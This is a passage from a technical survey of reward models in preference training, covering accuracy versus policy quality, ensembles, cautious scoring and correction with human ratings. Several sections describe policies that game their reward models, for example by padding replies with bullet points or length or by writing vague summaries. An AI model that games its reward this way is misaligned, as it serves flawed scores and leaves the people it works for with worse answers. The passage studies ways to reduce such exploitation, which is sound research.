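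Shang and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, a small Qwen model they trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. When it was rewarded only for satisfying both, it sometimes learned both. If the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work. Half credit can still help when a model almost never satisfies both constraints, because it may otherwise get no signal.

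### A test of adjusted accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this classification to adjust ranking accuracy so that a mistake doesn't count if every rejected output scores below the policy's average. Suppose a policy's replies average 0.6, and a reward model gives the preferred reply 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the adjusted version, because training would make both replies rarer.

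To test adjusted accuracy, researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the gain in a reference reward. Adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest adjusted accuracy also usually gave a gain closer to the best available than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

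Even so, no version of accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of at least 0.4 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. These correlations are for accuracy measured on the prompts used in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of the gains, which again suggests that the choice of pairs matters.

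### Judges that reason before they answer

Generative reward models offer another test, because reasoning before giving a verdict can make them more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately, at choosing the better of two stories. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to determine which story was better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used this judge as the reference and to label the data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

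At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train policies with an online form of direct preference optimisation, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one. In seven of eight combinations of policy and judge sizes, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

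The seven-out-of-eight result is less decisive than it appears. Only five of the eight differences had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and those intervals cover variation in which story comparisons went into the ratings, but not variation from retraining the judges and policies. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the reference's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning or the training method mattered.

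The reference is also a learned, answer-only judge, so it may share biases with the smaller ones. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it chose the answer-only policy's story 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, and readers might not rate those stories as highly as the reference did.

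One comparison avoids the difference in training method. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%. They did not report repeated runs, so the difference in policy quality could be ordinary variation between training runs.

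### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between policies trained with two judges of almost the same accuracy. On three benchmarks, the accuracies of the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding and general requests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests while its reward kept rising.

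The judges differed in the reasons they gave. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy could earn that judge's approval by adding bullet points to anything. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. (Another language model wrote the reference explanations and did the matching.)

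Across the seven judges tested, accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, while a score that also required the right reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But the low figures for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B, a judge that the policy could exploit. For the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81, so accuracy was a fairly good guide to policy quality in that small group.

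### Where higher accuracy does help

The strongest evidence that accuracy helps comes from best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 replies to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation more likely, but 0.87 is still far higher than any correlation Shang and colleagues found for policy training. Best-of-n avoids two of the problems above because the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect which reply is picked, and the policy does not change.

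With PPO, RewardBench 2 scores were useful only for telling bad reward models from adequate ones. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and had suitable training data, training raised that average to about 60, for any RewardBench 2 accuracy between 49.8 and 68.5.

Raychev and colleagues also found that accuracy helped when the difference was large. Training raised the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, and policies reached higher peak ratings with trained judges than with untrained ones, whether the judges reasoned or only gave answers. With answer-only judges, the policy peaked at 961 Elo points with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. The advantage didn't always last. The policy with the trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 but ended at 501, below the 542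 of the policy with the untrained reasoning judge.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that larger reward models trained better policies, but reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always do so. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer replies. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, reply length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3 points higher.

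A reward model that does well in best-of-n sampling may still train a poor policy. Fang and colleagues compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with several alternatives. Two of the alternatives did about as well as the Bradley–Terry model in best-of-n, but the policies trained against them with PPO soon got worse.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that meets a particular user's needs when both answers are of good general quality. The best reward model reached 76% in its strongest subject area. Ma and colleagues describe accuracy on the benchmark as strongly correlated with the quality of the resulting outputs, but the rank correlations were weak, at 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, though higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks. With only six reward models, a correlation of at least 0.37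 would appear about a quarter of the time even if accuracy and policy quality were unrelated. Testing each model on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area makes its accuracy precise but doesn't make up for having so few models to rank.

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to train their own reward model rather than download the one that tops a benchmark. They recommend copying the top model's training method and starting from a model of the same lineage as the policy.

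## Ways to reduce reward-model variance or limit its effect

A developer who follows this advice still has a single fitted reward model, with random error from the fitting. Some methods reduce this error, some make the policy respond less to doubtful scores, and some correct bias but usually add variance.

| Method | What it acts on | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several reward models | reward-model variance | errors the models share |
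| More ratings of the same kind | reward-model variance | bias in the ratings |
| Ratings of the policy's latest outputs | errors on those outputs | bias in the ratings |
| KL penalty, lower-bound scoring | the policy's response | errors in the scores |
| Spreading over plausible rewards | the policy's response | errors in the scores |
| Correction with fresh ratings | the gap between scores and ratings | bias in the ratings |

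### Averaging several reward models

Suppose a developer fits m reward models and averages their scores for an output. Each model's random error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of cσ² each. Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

variance of the average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)cσ²] / m² = σ²(1 + (m − 1)c) / m

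| Number of models | Variance, c = 0 | Variance, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.55σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50σ² |

If models have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them reduces variance no more than two independent models would. The same factor, 1 + (m − 1)c, made 100 ratings from ten raters equivalent to 36 ratings from separate people.

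The correlation comes from whatever the models have in common. If they are trained on the same ratings, they share the errors caused by chance features of those ratings, and only the error from the random seed averages out. Averaging does not change the bias b, so b does not appear in the formula.

In practice the correlation can be high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine language-model judges a labelling task with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The correlation is calculated across items, so it includes shared bias as well as shared random error.

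Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of averaged reward models, n, grows, the true reward of the policy trained on the average score approaches that of the ideal policy. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded, that the models are independent results of one fitting procedure, and that this procedure is right on average for every output. In the three-answer example with errors of 0.1, averaging four such models would halve the standard deviation of true reward between runs, from about 0.035 to 0.018, and reduce the small average loss to about a quarter of its size.

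The assumption that reward models are right on average is a strong one, and it can fail even when raters are unbiased. If all the models are trained on the same set of ratings, their average converges on a score that still contains the error in that set. Collecting new ratings for each model would solve this, but the developer could then pool those ratings and fit one model. When each model simply averages its ratings, the average of four models with 25 ratings each is exactly as good as one model with 100. The advantage of an ensemble over a single pooled model is that it reduces variation from the random seed.

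If the procedure has a bias b, the policy converges on the result of training against r* + b. For example, if raters prefer a reply that endorses bleach on wool by 60% to 40%, every model in the ensemble learns a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of that reply. At λ = 0.5, this gap multiplies the odds of the endorsing reply by 2.25, however many models the developer averages.

### Experiments with ensembles

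In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter reference reward model labelled pairs of outputs for 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They trained five small reward models on the same labels with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

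Ensembles improved the final reference reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. These tests used 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 replies. With flipped labels, using the plain mean still led to overoptimisation, but using either of the two cautious scores did not.

With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and lowered the reference reward almost not at all. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced its gains.

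All five models were trained on the same flipped labels, so averaging could only smooth out differences in how they fitted those labels. The flips were also random, so the experiment did not test what happens when raters share a preference for something like flattery.

*Helping or Herding?* used human ratings for two of its three tasks and introduced variation earlier, in pretraining. It pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. For each task, it then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

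The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their highest-scoring outputs differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A larger reward model fitted to the same ratings judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also did better than single models when a separate language model,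 PaLM 2, was the judge.

Different pretraining seeds helped more because reward models built on one pretrained model start with the same internal representation of text, so they tend to generalize from the ratings to unfamiliar outputs in the same way. When one reward model picked an output that it overrated, others from the same pretraining run usually overrated it too, while those from other runs gave it a much lower score. Varying the fine-tuning seeds therefore leaves c high unless the pretraining seeds vary too.

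Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring layers to one shared model and reached a reference reward similar to that of three separate reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison found that ensembles of small trainable add-ons inside the network protected better against reward hacking than ensembles of scoring layers. In both designs, the ensemble members share most of their parameters, so they lack the variety that made new pretraining seeds useful.

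### Errors that every model shares

Even when the models in an ensemble had different pretraining seeds, they shared some errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the ratings data were lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary has fewer claims that a checker can mark wrong.

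Some of these errors probably came from the raters, who slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. The data showed no such preference for lists, so the models may have made the same wrong guess about replies unlike the ones people had rated. More ratings of such replies could correct a wrong guess, but they could not correct a preference the raters really have.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement between models can reveal. They divide each model's error into a part common to all the models and a part of its own. For m models,

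variance of the average error = variance of shared part + (variance of own part)/m

expected disagreement = (m − 1)/m × variance of own part

where disagreement is the variance among the m scores for one output. Take five models whose shared and own errors each have variance 0.5. The average error then has a variance of 0.6, and the disagreement is 0.4. If the shared part is 0.05 and the own part 0.95, the variance of the average error falls to 0.24 while the disagreement rises to 0.76. The ensemble with more disagreement is the more accurate one.

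They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every model in the ensemble. If every model overrates replies with bullet points by 0.5, the scores are the same as they would be if bullet points made replies 0.5 better and the models were right. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a test with known answers or a new human judgement.

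A learned reference reward is a poor substitute for such evidence. Its own random errors enter the measured error of every model and look like shared error, which makes c seem higher than it is. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but the researchers had measured the errors against another learned model. Two such references from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

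### Scoring by a lower bound

Coste and colleagues' two cautious scores are examples of lower-bound scoring, which gives each output a score that its true reward probably exceeds. A common choice is the mean of the models' scores minus k times their standard deviation. The lowest of five scores works similarly, since it lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean if the errors are independent and normal.

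The justification is that selection favours overestimates. Suppose that for every output y, the true reward lies within a margin u(y) of r̂(y). Let π be the policy with the highest average lower bound, r̂ − u, and let π′ be any other policy. Leaving out the KL penalty,

true reward of π ≥ lower bound of π ≥ lower bound of π′ ≥ true reward of π′ − 2 × (average u over the outputs of π′)

The policy π therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs have small margins. The guarantee does not depend on π's own margins, so π cannot gain from outputs whose scores are merely uncertain.

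In an earlier example, good answers had exact scores, while useless answers had scores with errors whose standard deviation was 1. Ordinary training at λ = 0.33 lowered the true reward from 0.50 to 0.18. If we first subtract from each score the standard deviation of its error, the same training raises the true reward to 0.82. But if λ falls below 0.25, the largest overestimates outweigh the deduction, and useless answers again make up more than half of the policy's outputs. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that training on cautious scores still needed some KL penalty, but a much smaller one than training on a single reward model did.

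Penalizing disagreement among the reward models can lower the true reward when a good output is unusual. Suppose the wine-stained jumper has a dye that runs in water, and the best reply is to take it to a specialist cleaner. Few rated replies are similar, so the models disagree more about this one. The usual washing advice has a true reward of 1 and a standard deviation among the models of 0.1, while the unusual reply has 1.5 and 0.6. The models' average scores equal the true rewards, and the starting policy gives both replies equally often. At λ = 0.25, a policy trained on the average scores gives the unusual reply 88% of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.3, which reduces that share to 12%. The average true reward falls from 1.44 to 1.06.

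The deduction introduces a bias against unusual outputs in every fitting, so refitting would not help. The deduction also fails to protect against errors that all the models share. If every model scores lists too high by the same amount, that error does not make their scores differ, and the margin stays small.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so two reward models can agree on every difference and still give scores 5 points apart. An ensemble that uses the lowest score would then always take it from the same model. *Helping or Herding?* solves this by adding a small term to the fitting loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

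The evidence that combining reward models' scores cautiously works better than plain averaging is mixed. In *Helping or Herding?*, the method of combining scores made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any other. Cautious methods did slightly better with smaller reward models for summaries, though taking the lowest score was worse overall. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick from 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. The pick was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean and 10.8% with either the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement, a difference chance could easily explain. The test was weak because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. Caution clearly helped in Coste and colleagues' experiment, which used very small reward models and heavy label noise.

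### Spreading the policy over plausible rewards

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to a lower bound, which steers the policy away from outputs whose reward is uncertain. The paper's objective encourages the policy to produce several outputs that might each be best.

The developer starts with a set of plausible reward functions and a probability for each. An ensemble could supply one. Training draws a reward function from the set and several replies from the policy, and counts only the reward of the best reply:

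average over reward functions of E[highest reward among n replies]

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a person wants the short answer about the jumper and a 30% chance that they want the fuller one, and that only the right answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that gives the short answer with probability p scores, with two draws,

0.7 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.3 × [1 − p²]

This is highest at p = 0.7, where it reaches 0.79, compared with 0.70 for always giving the short answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that for any n ≥ 2, if the reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different single reply, the best policy gives all those replies equally often. A bonus for randomness, the usual way of keeping outputs varied, would also leave some probability on the bleach answer, which none of the reward functions favours.

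They say this variety does not lower expected reward, which is true when the reward functions are equally likely, because every mixture of the favoured replies then earns the same on average. In the 70/30 case, variety does lower expected reward if the person sees only one reply. Always giving the short answer satisfies 70% of people, while the spread policy satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

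In return, the outcome depends less on which reward function is right. If the 70/30 split describes doubt about what everyone wants, the policy that always gives the short answer scores either 1 or 0, and the spread policy scores either 0.7 or 0.3. Spreading therefore suits products that show people several drafts, or developers who will accept a lower average to avoid the worst case.

The method also trains the policy to give some overrated replies. Suppose four of five reward models score a good answer highest and the fifth wrongly scores a useless one highest. If each model rewards only its top-scoring answer, the policy with two draws per prompt learns to give the useless answer 20% of the time. Lower-bound scoring would nearly eliminate the useless answer, but it would also nearly eliminate an excellent answer that only one model scored highly.

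### Which ratings to collect

Better ratings can reduce the reward model's error itself, but a developer with a fixed budget has to decide which ratings to collect. One option is to have more people judge each item. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the share of raters who prefer one reply to another within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 97 ratings when opinion is evenly split and 35 when 90% agree.

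Rating more items is usually a better use of the money. Suppose the reward model needs the average approval of one kind of answer, and the developer can pay for N yes/no ratings, with k raters for each answer. If approval differs between answers with variance 0.05, and ratings of the same answer differ with variance 0.20, the average has variance

(0.05k + 0.20) / N

For 1,000 ratings, this is 0.00025 with one rater per answer and 0.00045 with five. Adding raters per answer reduces only the variance from rater disagreement, while adding answers reduces both sources of variance. Using several raters per answer is still worthwhile for measuring disagreement, finding careless raters, and labeling test sets that need trustworthy labels.

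Lin and colleagues discard pairs on which raters would probably disagree. They fit a first reward model, measure the gap between the rewards it gives the two responses in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps. To check whether the gap predicts agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. GPT-4 also judged policies to be better when their reward models had been fitted to the filtered data.

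Filtering reduces noise but can introduce bias. If the first model overrates long replies, it will assign large score gaps to pairs in which one reply is much longer, and the filter will keep those pairs. Discarding pairs with similar scores also removes evidence about how small some gaps are, which matters because the policy responds to the size of the gaps.

The most effective way to limit overoptimisation is to rate the policy's current outputs. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, the starting policy gave an overrated bad answer 1% of the time, and training at λ = 0.2 raised its share to 60%. A sample of 100 outputs from the starting policy has a 37% chance of not including the bad answer, while a sample of 100 from the trained policy would include it about 60 times. Refitting the reward model with ratings of the trained policy's outputs would lower the bad answer's score, although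 the next round of training might then find another overrated answer.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a shift from fitting a reward model once before training to this kind of repeated refitting. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had already collected comparisons throughout training. Repeated refitting keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's current outputs, but it doesn't change the raters' preferences.

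Developers can also ask people to rate the outputs on which an ensemble disagrees most. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving found that this worked no better for language reward models than choosing outputs at random. This method also steers raters away from errors that the models share, because the models agree on those outputs.

### Correcting scores with fresh ratings

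A small number of new ratings can correct the average of a large number of scores. Suppose a policy produces N replies, which the reward model scores, and people rate a separate random sample of n replies, which the reward model scores as well. The corrected estimate of the policy's average rating is

mean score of the N replies + mean of (human rating − score) over the n rated replies

Its expected value is E[score] + E[rating] − E[score], which equals E[rating], whatever errors the reward model makes. The variance is

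Var(score)/N + Var(rating − score)/n

For example, suppose 10,000 replies have an average score of 4.2 out of 5, and people rate another 100 replies an average of 0.5 below their scores. The corrected estimate is 3.7. Let the ratings have variance 1 and the scores variance 0.36, with a correlation of 0.6. The difference between rating and score then has variance 1 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.64. If the true bias is 0.5, the options compare as follows:

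| Estimate | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scores | 0.5 | 0.00004 | 0.25 |
| 100 ratings | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Scores corrected with 100 ratings | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

The correction adds a variance of 0.0064, which scoring more replies cannot reduce. Even so, the 100 ratings are as informative as about 155 would be without the reward model. If the scores predicted the ratings badly enough, the difference between the two would vary more than the ratings themselves, and the developer would do better to ignore the scores.

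The correction removes only the gap between the reward model's scores and human ratings, so any bias in the ratings remains. The sample also has to come from the policy under evaluation, because the reward model's errors change with the policy.

### Correction during training

To affect the trained policy, the correction has to apply to something that differs between outputs, such as the gradient that updates the parameters. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would have no effect, because the constant cancels.

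Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use a few human labels to correct many labels from another model. In its simplest form, each update uses

gradient from many model labels + a × (gradient from human labels − gradient from model labels on the same examples)

Setting a to 1 removes the bias of the model labels, and setting it to 0 ignores the human ones. Frankel and colleagues prove that every unbiased method of this kind has a variance of at least S/n for n human-labelled examples, where S is the part of the variation in the human-label gradients that the model-label gradients cannot predict. More model labels do not lower this limit. When model labels are plentiful, the weight with the smallest expected squared error is

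a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias. The same formula applies to the estimate of the average rating, where S/n is 0.0064. With a bias of 0.5, the best weight is 0.98, which is almost full correction. With a bias of 0.05, it is 0.28, and the expected squared error is 0.0018, compared with 0.0064 for full correction and 0.0025 for none. Insisting on an unbiased estimate would then make the error more than three times as large.

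Frankel and colleagues estimate the weight as training proceeds. They applied the method to reward models, direct preference optimisation and GRPO, with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. It did better than earlier corrections that allow no bias. The variance in their analysis is gradient noise, and they assume a new random batch of human-labelled examples at every step. If a developer reuses the same few hundred human labels throughout training, the errors in those labels do not average out.

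Another difficulty is that the available ratings are often of the starting policy's outputs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapt the correction to this case in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's outputs to the starting policy's, first with a preference model and then by correcting that estimate with the human choices. Each correction is weighted by π(y)/π₀(y), the new policy's probability of producing output y divided by the starting policy's, so that the ratings count as if the new policy had produced the outputs.

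The method is called doubly robust because its estimate converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the starting policy's probabilities are correct. Those probabilities can be wrong when the rated outputs came from a different language model. If both are slightly wrong, the bound on the policy's loss depends on the product of their errors, so errors of 20% and 10% contribute in proportion to 0.02. The corresponding bound for PPO includes the reward model's full error.

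The weights can make the correction very noisy. Each rating of the bad answer whose share rose from 1% to 60% counts 60 times. Xu and colleagues assume in their theory that the weights stay below some constant, and in practice they cap them, which reintroduces some bias. The correction is therefore least reliable when the policy has moved furthest from the rated outputs, which is also when correction is most needed.

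The experiments used GPT-4o to compare outputs from policies trained in different ways. On summaries, the doubly robust method won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of direct preference optimisation. On assistant dialogues, a version of the method with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and was about level with ordinary direct preference optimisation.
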